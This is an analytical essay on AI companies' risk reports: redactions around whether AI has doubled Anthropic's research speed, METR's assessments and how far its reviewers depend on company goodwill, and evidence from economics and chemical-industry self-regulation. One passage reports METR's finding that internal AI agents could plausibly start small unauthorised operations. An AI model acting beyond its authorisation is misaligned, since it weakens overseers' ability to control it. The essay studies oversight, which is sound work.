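The clearest known difference between a public and a private risk report concerns a single number. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), by Ajeya Cotra of METR, summarises the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's policy. The company reaches it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Whether AI has doubled the speed of research is therefore about the most important fact in the report.

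In the public version of its August 2026 report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. But that version also included a sentence that the public version left out: "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

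According to Brinsa, METR used numbers from the private version to calculate the speed-up behind one of the company's main indicators, and got 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

The public wording was literally true of that indicator, and Anthropic seems to have believed the real figure was lower. But 1.97 is within 2% of the threshold, and nobody can measure the speed of research that precisely. Readers of the public version would have concluded that the company had not passed its own threshold, while those who saw the private version would have learned that it might already have done so. Publishing this doubt would not have revealed any trade secrets, so the usual reasons for redaction do not explain the difference very well.

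METR accepted Anthropic's "low" rating for the July models but doubted its statement about the threshold, which METR thought the models might have crossed. These judgements are compatible because the threshold gives early warning of how fast more powerful models will arrive, so it can be crossed while the current ones are still fairly safe.

METR published this on 5 November, 83 days after the report came out and 113 days after the date the report describes. If research was moving at double speed, those 113 days brought as much progress as more than seven months at the old rate. A later section covers what happened after Anthropic acknowledged the threshold.

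### How fast is Anthropic speeding up?

METR's separate assessment covers October 2026, three months after the period in the August report, and METR had much better access for it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

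Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. The part of the evidence that the public can see comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score:

- In METR's main analysis, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
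- That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. With other assumptions about how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed, the estimate falls anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.
- When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are.

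At the low end of these ranges, not much has changed, while at the high end Anthropic is making nearly three years of progress in one. News coverage mostly reported figures from the middle. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) led with development "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI mattered a lot in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic's staff had no consensus about AI's share.

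In informal polls on the company's chat system, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, shows how this figure can be consistent with a doubling, even though the two seem far apart.

She notes that models improve through both more computing power and better methods. If only the methods start improving faster, they have to improve more than twice as fast as before to double the overall pace. She suggests about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which follows if better methods previously supplied between half and two thirds of the progress. She widens this range to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's contribution.

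Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, a 2- to 3-fold improvement requires the work to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she estimates about 10 times. This is close to the staff's figure of 12, but the assumptions are so rough that the match may be luck.

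Adding the most recent unreleased models raised the estimate only modestly, from about 1.7 to about 1.9, but it made it much less plausible that the data showed a single jump with the pace otherwise unchanged. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could explain the data that way, but he thinks the internal models rule it out. He notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed outside researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz thinks people should have expected the acceleration anyway because company staff had been warning about it. He may be right, but people can dismiss warnings more easily than data.

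### The evidence that stayed private

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the reviewers could share their highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic made the redactions to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

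METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had used its powers, and to state whether its findings depended on what was missing. It published a table of what it could not discuss, which Bot Mutiny summarises as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra adds that the redactions include METR's reasons for thinking AI is now the main cause. Readers therefore get the 1.9 and its interval, but have to take the 80% largely on trust.

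Anthropic's argument deserves some weight. The main worry about automated research is that AI development will become too fast to control, and a public guide to speeding it up would increase that risk. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who serves as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, McCandlish also called the redacted details commercially sensitive. This makes the argument hard to evaluate, because a company would want to keep the same facts from its competitors even if it did not care about safety.

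Unlike in 2025, METR did not endorse the redactions. It recorded Anthropic's reason and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The subject probably explains much of the difference. A company can explain why a model seems well behaved without revealing much about how to build one, but evidence about the speed of research consists largely of such information. This problem will therefore get worse as automated research becomes a bigger part of the risk.

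Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting any assessment at all, and he praises Anthropic for allowing it. He suggests that Congress should demand the full version. That would at least separate the two reasons for secrecy, because Congress could see the evidence in confidence without OpenAI seeing it.

Cotra had raised a deeper objection six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), arguing that it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI companies. Financial auditors check accounts against settled standards, but there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. She argues that such standards won't develop if the evidence stays private, because other researchers can't debate how to interpret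 it. On this view, a trusted reviewer with full access is a poor substitute for publication, even if the reviewer gets everything right.

### Reviewers who need to be invited back

METR doesn't depend on Anthropic for money. It took no payment for the November assessment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free. In August, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But it needs access, which each company grants voluntarily and can withdraw.

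METR is unusually open about how the companies' control over information affects its work. In its pilot assessment of internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small unauthorised operations but could not make them very hard to shut down. None of the four companies had the right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But until a company approved the release of its private information, it could have left the pilot without the public finding out. The companies could also have material removed, and METR noted a removal only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions.

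The need to stay on good terms with the companies also affected smaller decisions. METR set "a relatively high bar" for challenging redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and in some cases left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and each of these choices is reasonable, but together they make the public report somewhat more favorable to the companies than the evidence was.

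Anthropic's terms have varied a good deal between reviews. It could have vetoed publication of the October 2026 review of the misalignment section. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed some wording and a point of method, but none of their conclusions. However, a reviewer who knows about a veto may soften a criticism in advance, even if the company never uses it. METR expects different terms in future. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

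Midway through the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion, so nothing suggests Anthropic was suppressing a bad result, but the public still doesn't know what the split was. One member of METR's team had also discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Few people can judge this evidence, and the companies they would be judging are keen to hire them. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

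Despite this, METR said publicly that Anthropic's February argument was inadequate and that its August wording was less informative than it should have been. After the first criticism, in May, Anthropic gave METR more access. This is decent evidence that METR is willing to criticise a company that gives it access, but it comes from only one company, which had staked its reputation on openness. A developer that expected a bad review could decline to be reviewed.

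### The dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers also depend on employees who will talk to them frankly. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were related to raising safety concerns or speaking out.

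The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. A company that gives an evaluator access to its secrets needs rules about who can share what, and someone can break those rules with good intentions. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, an employee who reads about the case may well decide to tell the next evaluator as little as possible.

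The law offers such an employee little reassurance, because SB 53's whistleblower protections don't extend to someone who takes a concern only to METR.

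## How is disclosure supposed to change what a company does?

A risk report, even a complete and accurate one, makes people safer only if someone acts on it. The usual hope is that outsiders will read it and pressure the company into changing its conduct. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, compared 18 disclosure policies, from nutrition labels to company accounts, to find out when this works. They started as sceptics but came to think that some policies clearly worked and others were costly failures.

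### From reading to acting

*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes disclosure as a cycle. A rule makes a company publish information it would otherwise have kept to itself. People outside the company notice the information, make sense of it and change what they do. The company then notices the change, works out the reason for it and responds. If any of these steps fails, the process stops.

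The response to disclosure also has to be useful. If shoppers read nutrition labels and switch to cookies with fewer calories but more saturated fat, the labels have changed behaviour without reducing heart disease. Similarly, a customer might read about Anthropic's failed biological filters and move to a rival that has published nothing. That would not make the world safer, and it would teach both companies that disclosing problems loses customers.

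People tend to use information only if it helps them get something they want, reaches them when they are deciding, and makes sense to them. Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles meet all three conditions with one letter in the window. The safety sheets that American employers post about hazardous chemicals meet them much less well. Fung and colleagues cite a study in which workers understood only about 60% of the information on the sheets. Even workers who understood it found it daunting to change jobs or persuade managers to use different chemicals.

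A 186-page risk report with loosely defined ratings looks more like a chemical safety sheet than a hygiene grade. Most people will learn what it contains only if a journalist, a blogger or a group like METR reads it for them. But companies sometimes act before anyone reads what they disclose. Some food manufacturers introduced healthier products well before nutrition labels became compulsory, because they expected customers to react to the labels. An AI company might likewise repair a safeguard because it will soon have to describe the safeguard in public.

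### Who could put pressure on an AI company?

A business that buys access to an AI model has good reason to care whether the model leaks its data or deletes its files, but much less reason to care about catastrophic risk, even if it fully believes the risk report. Suppose a firm with 8,000 employees switches to a safer but less capable model. The firm bears the whole cost of switching, but if the danger falls evenly on the world's 8 billion people, its staff get a millionth of the benefit. Customers also can't boycott a model that isn't for sale, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

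Investors are better readers, since many of them study long documents for a living, and a company that needs their money will listen to them. But they don't bear the full cost of a disaster. If a company worth $500 billion does $5 trillion of damage, its shareholders can lose at most a tenth of that through their shares. Some of the most alarming facts may even please them. If Anthropic reports that AI has doubled the speed of its research, a shareholder might reasonably buy more shares because of news that a worried citizen would see as a reason for caution.

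Employees are probably the audience best placed to act on a risk report. They understand the evidence, and Anthropic must show the full report to at least 200 of its staff. They can also threaten to leave, because rival companies want to hire people with their skills. But many own shares in the company, and those who resign over safety leave the decisions to colleagues who worry less about it.

An insurer could charge a company higher premiums for weak safeguards, so that managers would see the cost of a vague danger in this year's budget. That is plausible for ordinary accidents, which insurers can estimate from past claims and afford to cover. It is much less plausible for a catastrophe, because an insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion has no financial reason, under that policy, to care whether a disaster does $1 billion of damage or $1 trillion.

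Rivals may act on a report even if none of their customers has noticed it. After reading about Anthropic's failed filters, they may check their own to avoid the same embarrassment. They may also learn how close they are to the leading company, which could make them less careful.

Governments can also act on risk reports, which matters most to people who have no dealings with the company. A farmer in Kenya can't put pressure on it as a customer, shareholder or employee could. For a report to protect her, some government probably has to act on it, and that government may not be her own. Governments need expert staff and legal powers to do this, but California's law gives officials no general power to block a model.

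The politics of disclosure also tend to favour the companies. *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?*, a chapter of *Full Disclosure*, explains that the costs fall on a few organisations that have a strong reason to lobby, while the benefits are spread thinly over a large public. Legislators often create disclosure rules after a scandal and then neglect them. The rules tend to improve if users organise, or if some of the disclosing companies gain from stricter rules. Anthropic might gain from them, because it already publishes more than its rivals and stricter rules could require them to match it.

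The book's last chapter, *Targeted Transparency in the Information Age*, lists conditions under which disclosure works best, and AI catastrophe fits several of them badly. One condition is that people agree on how to measure the problem, which AI researchers do not yet do. Another is that it is acceptable for some people to end up safer than others. Congress banned lead in gasoline instead of labelling it because lead can damage children's brains and legislators did not want some communities to breathe more of it than others. With AI, if nine companies respond to public pressure and a tenth does not, everyone is still exposed to the risk from the tenth. The chapter recommends disclosure as a complement to other kinds of regulation, not a replacement for them.

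### Why silence should give a company away

In 1981, two economists showed that a company's silence can be as revealing as a bad report. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller of boxes that each hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller can't lie, and the buyers know that he has counted the apples. If he promises at least six on the label, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. By the same reasoning, they should conclude that a box with no label is empty.

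In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) gets the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but can't misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is very bad, so the salesman does best by revealing everything. This holds only if communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when something is missing.

Suppose many AI companies have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each knows its own score and can prove it for free, and customers pay more for a model from a safer company. If a company doesn't disclose its score, customers assume it has the average score of the companies that don't disclose.

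- At first, all the companies are silent, so customers take each of them for a 50. Every company above 50 gains by proving its score.
- The silent companies now score between 0 and 50, and customers take them for a 25. Every company above 25 comes forward.
- The average falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, then to about 3, and each time the better half of the silent companies come forward.

After five rounds, only companies scoring below about 3 are still silent. Economists call this unravelling. If unravelling worked for AI, a law against lying in risk reports would be enough to get companies to publish them.

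The case for disclosure depends heavily on the assumption that companies can prove what they say. A doctor can prove which medical school he attended, but Grossman points out that he can't easily prove he is "the best ulcer doctor in the world". A risk rating of "low" is more like the claim to be the best doctor. When buyers can't check quality, a seller can offer a warranty instead. A carmaker, for example, can promise to pay if the car breaks down, and buyers will be suspicious of one that offers less than full cover. But no AI company could pay for a global catastrophe, so warranties are least useful for the most serious risks.

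Unravelling also depends on someone rewarding safety. If customers pay a company that scores 90 on safety no more than one that scores 10, neither company has a reason to disclose its score, so unravelling can't solve the problem of indifferent customers.

### When a company can afford to stay silent

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops early if disclosure is costly. According to Smith's Stanford lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, the borderline company's score, minus the cost of disclosure, must equal the average score of the companies that stay silent. If the borderline score is T, the silent companies average T/2. With a disclosure cost of 10 points, T − 10 = T/2, so T is 20. A company that scores 18 would get only 8 by disclosing, but customers will assume it scores 10 if it stays silent. If disclosure cost 50 points or more, no company would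 disclose.

The cost of disclosure might be the price of the tests or the value of the secrets that a report reveals to competitors. In Verrecchia's model, this cost is the same for every company, an assumption that economists have criticised. In AI it is probably highest for the companies with the most valuable methods, which are often the ones the public most needs to hear from. Disclosures that hurt a company can also benefit everyone else if competitors learn from them how to make their models safer.

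Ronald Dye found another way for companies to stay silent in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, published in 1985. He assumed that some managers have no information to disclose and can't prove that they have none. Suppose 20% of the AI companies have never tested their models. Customers can't tell them apart from companies that are hiding bad results, and the untested companies are average, with a score of 50. The borderline score is again the one that customers attribute to a silent company:

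T = [0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × (T/100) × (T/2)] ÷ [0.2 + 0.8 × (T/100)]

The borderline score is about 31. Companies that have tested their models and score below 31 stay silent, and customers treat them as if they had scored 31, although they average only about 15. If the share of untested companies fell to 5%, the borderline would drop to about 18. So a law that required every company to test its models would lower customers' opinion of silent companies, even if it didn't require anyone to publish the results.

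Finally, readers may not draw the inference at all. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it, but could not lie about it. The other player guessed the number. The guesser earned more for a closer guess, and the first player earned more for a higher guess. If everybody reasoned like Grossman's buyers, players would hide only the 1s, and guessers would take silence to mean a 1.

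Instead, players revealed favourable numbers and hid unfavourable ones, and many of the guessers were not suspicious enough when a number was withheld. The players with the secrets predicted the guessers' reactions fairly well, so hiding bad numbers was a sensible strategy. The guessers made these mistakes when they did not get repeated feedback. Readers of risk reports get almost no feedback, because they rarely learn how dangerous a model really was.

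In the 0-to-100 example, suppose half of the customers reason perfectly and the other half assume every silent company scores 50. Suppose also that a company's income depends on customers' average estimate of its score. Every company that scores below 33 then stays silent, even though disclosure is free and all the companies have tested their models. A VoxEU column on the experiment concludes that policymakers should help customers interpret silence. For AI, one way to do this is to publish lists of the documents each company has left out, as the academic scorecards already do.

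None of these models explains why a company would volunteer bad news, as Anthropic did in August. Smith notes that managers often do, and that the models fail to predict it because they assume managers care only about the current share price. Managers may also want a reputation for candour, or fear a lawsuit if the news comes out later. Those motives are probably strongest in a company that expects outsiders to find out anyway.

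### Does admitting a conflict of interest make advice worse?

The companies that write risk reports have a lot to gain from concluding that the risk is low. The standard remedy is to disclose the conflict of interest so that readers can allow for it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that this can backfire. In the experiment, some participants estimated the value of jars of coins after a brief look from a distance, and earned more for accuracy. Advisers, who could examine the jars closely, sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the participant's estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. Some of the participants whose advisers gained from high estimates were told how their adviser was paid.

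| How the adviser was paid | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| For accurate estimates | About $16 | About $14 |
| For high estimates, undisclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| For high estimates, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Disclosure led the advisers to inflate their advice by another $4. The people they advised became more sceptical, but not enough to cancel this out, so their estimates went up when they should have gone down.

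Cain and colleagues give two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect people to discount what they say. They may also feel morally licensed to exaggerate because the other person has had fair warning. Their follow-up paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), examined both mechanisms.

Other experiments have found that feedback, penalties and social norms reduce these effects. Cain and Banker reply in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020) that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. They think disclosed conflicts are still dangerous in fields such as medicine.

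The experiment with jars of coins is only loosely comparable to disclosure by AI companies. Its advisers had no reputation to protect, while Anthropic publishes repeatedly and METR checks some of its work. The advisers also admitted a bias, and their behavior doesn't show that a company that admits a danger will feel freer to create it. But the possibility is worth taking seriously. For example, Anthropic's admission that its work speeds up AI development elsewhere may feel to the company and its readers like a way of dealing with the problem.

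### What happens when rivals know where they stand

Disclosure could also make a race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model several teams competing to build a powerful AI first. Chance determines how capable each team is. Each team then chooses how many precautions to take, and precautions slow it down. The fastest team wins, and the chance of disaster depends on the precautions it skipped. The teams can't negotiate, and no regulator can intervene. In this model, the danger grows as teams learn more about their own capabilities and each other's.

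Suppose full precautions slow a team by 100 points, and two teams are so hostile that each thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. Both know that the leader is 20 points ahead. The leader can give up only 20 points of speed for precautions, because if it gave up more, its rival could win by taking fewer precautions. That leaves an 80% chance of disaster. With a 70-point lead, the chance would be 30%.

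Solving the model for two teams gives the average chance of disaster before anyone knows how capable the teams will be. In the last row, each team values a rival's safe victory half as much as its own.

| | Neither team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully hostile, capability from 0 to 100 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Fully hostile, capability from 0 to 200 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
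| Half as hostile, capability from 0 to 100 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the danger is lowest when companies know no one's capability, including their own, but that isn't realistic because AI companies test their own models. If they published the results, each company would know everyone's capability instead of only its own. This would leave the danger unchanged in the first row, raise it in the second and lower it in the third. The paper's warning is therefore a weaker argument against risk reports than it first appears.

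In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager also find that information can make a race either safer or more dangerous. In their model, too, rivals can give up safety for speed. Openness makes them safer if they learn that they are far apart, because the leader has room to be careful and the others have less hope of catching up. If they learn that they are close, they become more reckless.

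What a company publishes therefore matters as much as how much it publishes. An account of a broken filter helps rivals fix their own filters but reveals much less about which company is ahead than a test score for an unreleased model does. A risk report can't leave such scores out altogether, because the danger from a model depends on what it can do. A company could give the most sensitive scores to a government in confidence and publish its safety failures.

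## What did voluntary disclosure achieve in other dangerous industries?

Chemical manufacturers, developers of self-driving cars and large emitters of greenhouse gases have all made voluntary safety or environmental promises and reported on their own progress. The results have mostly been poor. The best evidence comes from the chemical industry. Since 1987, US law has made factories report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, so economists can check what these companies did.

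### The chemical industry's pledge

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990, only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% in 1980. Most people didn't distinguish between companies, so even careful companies suffered for others' mistakes. The industry's main US trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to join.

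*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 paper by King and Lenox, describes the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, which had ten guiding principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. Like many AI safety frameworks, the codes specified what procedures companies should have but let them set their own targets. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount, and a company could meet it by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the industry association. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

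Members were also supposed to make their safety and environmental policies public. In 1992, a campaign group called 192 participating plants to ask nine questions about those policies. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% of the plants responded, and only 17% of those, or about 19 plants, answered every question. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, a quarter of the plants were able and willing to share what the programme required.

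### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that amount. Companies with worse scores were more likely to join Responsible Care.

Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, at 0.045 points a year on a scale where companies' scores had a standard deviation of 0.8. It stopped being statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, but that test is inconclusive because it relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Overall, the data give no sign that Responsible Care made members better and only weak evidence that it made them worse.

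After 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped improve non-members more than members, perhaps by drawing campaigners' attention to them. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox credits the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

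Simply comparing Responsible Care members with non-members can mislead, since a company might join because it finds pollution hard to reduce. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) addresses this problem by using the fact that a company joins on behalf of all its plants. If local pressure forces a company to clean up its plant in New Jersey, joining costs less because the company has to do some of the work anyway. If it joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nothing about that plant has changed. Economists can then compare plants like the one in Louisiana with similar plants whose owners stayed out.

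Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase would cancel roughly four years of progress. The exact size is doubtful, because an earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a somewhat smaller sample and found increases of 7–9% in pollution relative to plant size, and only in some versions of the analysis. But neither the draft nor the later paper found that the programme reduced the average member plant's pollution.

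King and Lenox think a promise to pollute less can lead to more pollution because membership can act as a "smoke screen". Without a common programme, each company responds to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders can learn from the differences. Once every company can point to the same codes, the bad ones are harder to spot and have less reason to improve. A dozen AI companies with similar-looking safety frameworks could create the same problem.

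### A better result for accidents

The same economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a more favourable conclusion about safety in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* They examined 304 accidents between 1988 and 2001 that each killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 of these accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 for other plants. But after adjusting for how hazardous the plants were and which companies chose to join, the economists estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%.

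This estimate calls for some caution. It implies that without the programme, members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents a year per 100 plants, almost four times the rate at other plants. It is significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than economists usually use, and the effect on fatal accidents wasn't significant. When the economists instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants. Even that would be worthwhile, since it means about seven fewer serious accidents a year for every 1,000 plants.

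Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the contrast with pollution by comparing what each kind of improvement cost the company with what the company gained. An explosion damages the company's own plant, injures its own workers and raises its insurance costs, and better management can prevent some explosions fairly cheaply. Chief executives had to sign safety reports, and leading companies pressed those that lagged behind at regional meetings, which probably made managers more attentive. Reducing pollution, however, often required expensive new equipment, and much of the benefit went to people outside the company.

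If AI companies respond the same way, voluntary reporting should help most to prevent failures that hurt the company itself, such as a model deleting the company's code or leaking customers' data. It should help less with dangers that fall mostly on other people, including most of the catastrophes that risk reports cover.

Even the improvement in accidents may not have lasted. When Li and colleagues ran a similar analysis on data from 1995 to 2010, they found no significant effect. They suggest that the programme helped only in its early years, or that the rest of the industry caught up.

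### What outside certification changed

Critics had long faulted Responsible Care for its lack of outside checks. Andrew King argues in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes need clear, impartial evaluation of members' compliance, and pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. The trade association approved compulsory certification in 2002. From 2005, every member had to get its management practices certified by an independent body and renew the certificate every three years.

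*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, looking at members and non-members of a voluntary program before and after it introduced third-party certification. It found no discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same kind of comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years and also found no significant effect.

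These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes that an outside check can make up for a weak promise, although a small benefit from certification could have gone undetected. One likely reason for the disappointing results is that the certifiers examined how a company managed its plants, and a well-run management system can have unambitious targets. Anthropic's roughly annual outside review of whether it follows its own procedures has the same limitation. METR's reviews are more promising because METR asks whether the company is right about the danger.

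### The 33/50 programme

In 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched its 33/50 programme, which aimed to cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined, and they accounted for over 60% of the 1988 emissions. *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) explains that no company had to accept a target of its own, and the EPA did not penalise those that refused to join or later dropped out. Companies that took part got good publicity and a certificate.

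Emissions covered by the EPA's voluntary 33/50 programme had fallen by half by 1994, a year ahead of schedule. But GAO's *Toxic Substances*, a 1994 report by Congress's auditors, found that 40% of the reductions took place before the programme existed. Bi and Khanna (2008), in *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, note that two of the programme's 17 chemicals damaged the ozone layer, and an international treaty was already phasing them out. Emissions of those two fell by 86%, while emissions of the other 15 fell by 40%. The National Academies add that a company could get credit for replacing a chemical for purely technical reasons, and that the EPA's own evaluation couldn't separate the programme's effect from other causes.

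Economists have long disagreed about whether joining the EPA's voluntary 33/50 programme led companies to pollute less. M. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that joining led chemical companies to reduce their toxic releases significantly. Vidovic and N. Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, argued that emissions were already falling, and that the earlier result disappears after accounting for reductions companies had made before the programme and for changes that affected all companies in a given year. But Robert Innes and Abdoul Sam, who also allowed for trends over time and differences between industries, found that companies that joined cut their emissions more than those that didn't.

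Part of the difficulty is deciding which plants took part. The EPA counted a company as a participant even if only one of its plants joined. In their 2008 draft, Bi and Khanna counted 5,832 plants belonging to participating companies, of which only 1,033 had signed up themselves. Treating all of them as participants could hide a real effect. The published version, *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Bi and Khanna 2012), found that plants that signed up reduced their releases significantly faster than plants that didn't. The draft had estimated that their annual rate of reduction was 35% higher than that of the other plants.

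| Study | Data | Comparison | Did joining reduce releases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna and Damon, 1999 | Chemical companies, 1991–93 | Companies that joined and companies that didn't | Yes |
| Vidovic and Khanna, 2007 | Companies in 19 industry groups, 1991–95 | Companies that joined and companies that didn't | No |
| Vidovic and Khanna, 2011 | 2,034 plants owned by 197 companies that joined, 1991–95 | Plants that signed up and other plants of participating companies | No |
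| Bi and Khanna, 2012 | Individual plants, 1988–95 | Plants that signed up and all other plants | Yes |

The two plant-level studies don't measure quite the same thing. If a company that joined cleaned up all its plants, including those that never signed up, a comparison among its plants would not show the improvement. The programme may therefore have helped, but probably by much less than the headline figure.

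It is also hard to tell what Anthropic's roadmap achieved. The company met one of its goals almost three months early, but that could mean that the goal motivated people, that it was easy, or that the work was already under way. Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008) reports that Nicole Darnall and a colleague pooled nine studies of voluntary environmental programmes, found disappointing results, and linked them to weak goals. Darnall advised setting specific, challenging goals. Anthropic chose its goals partly by asking the people who would do the work what was feasible, which may favour easy ones.

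### Self-driving cars

In September 2017, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) invited companies testing self-driving vehicles to publish voluntary safety self-assessments. It suggested 12 topics, including where a vehicle could operate, how it detected other road users, what it did when something failed, and how the company had tested it. Companies didn't need the agency's approval and could put vehicles on the road without publishing anything.

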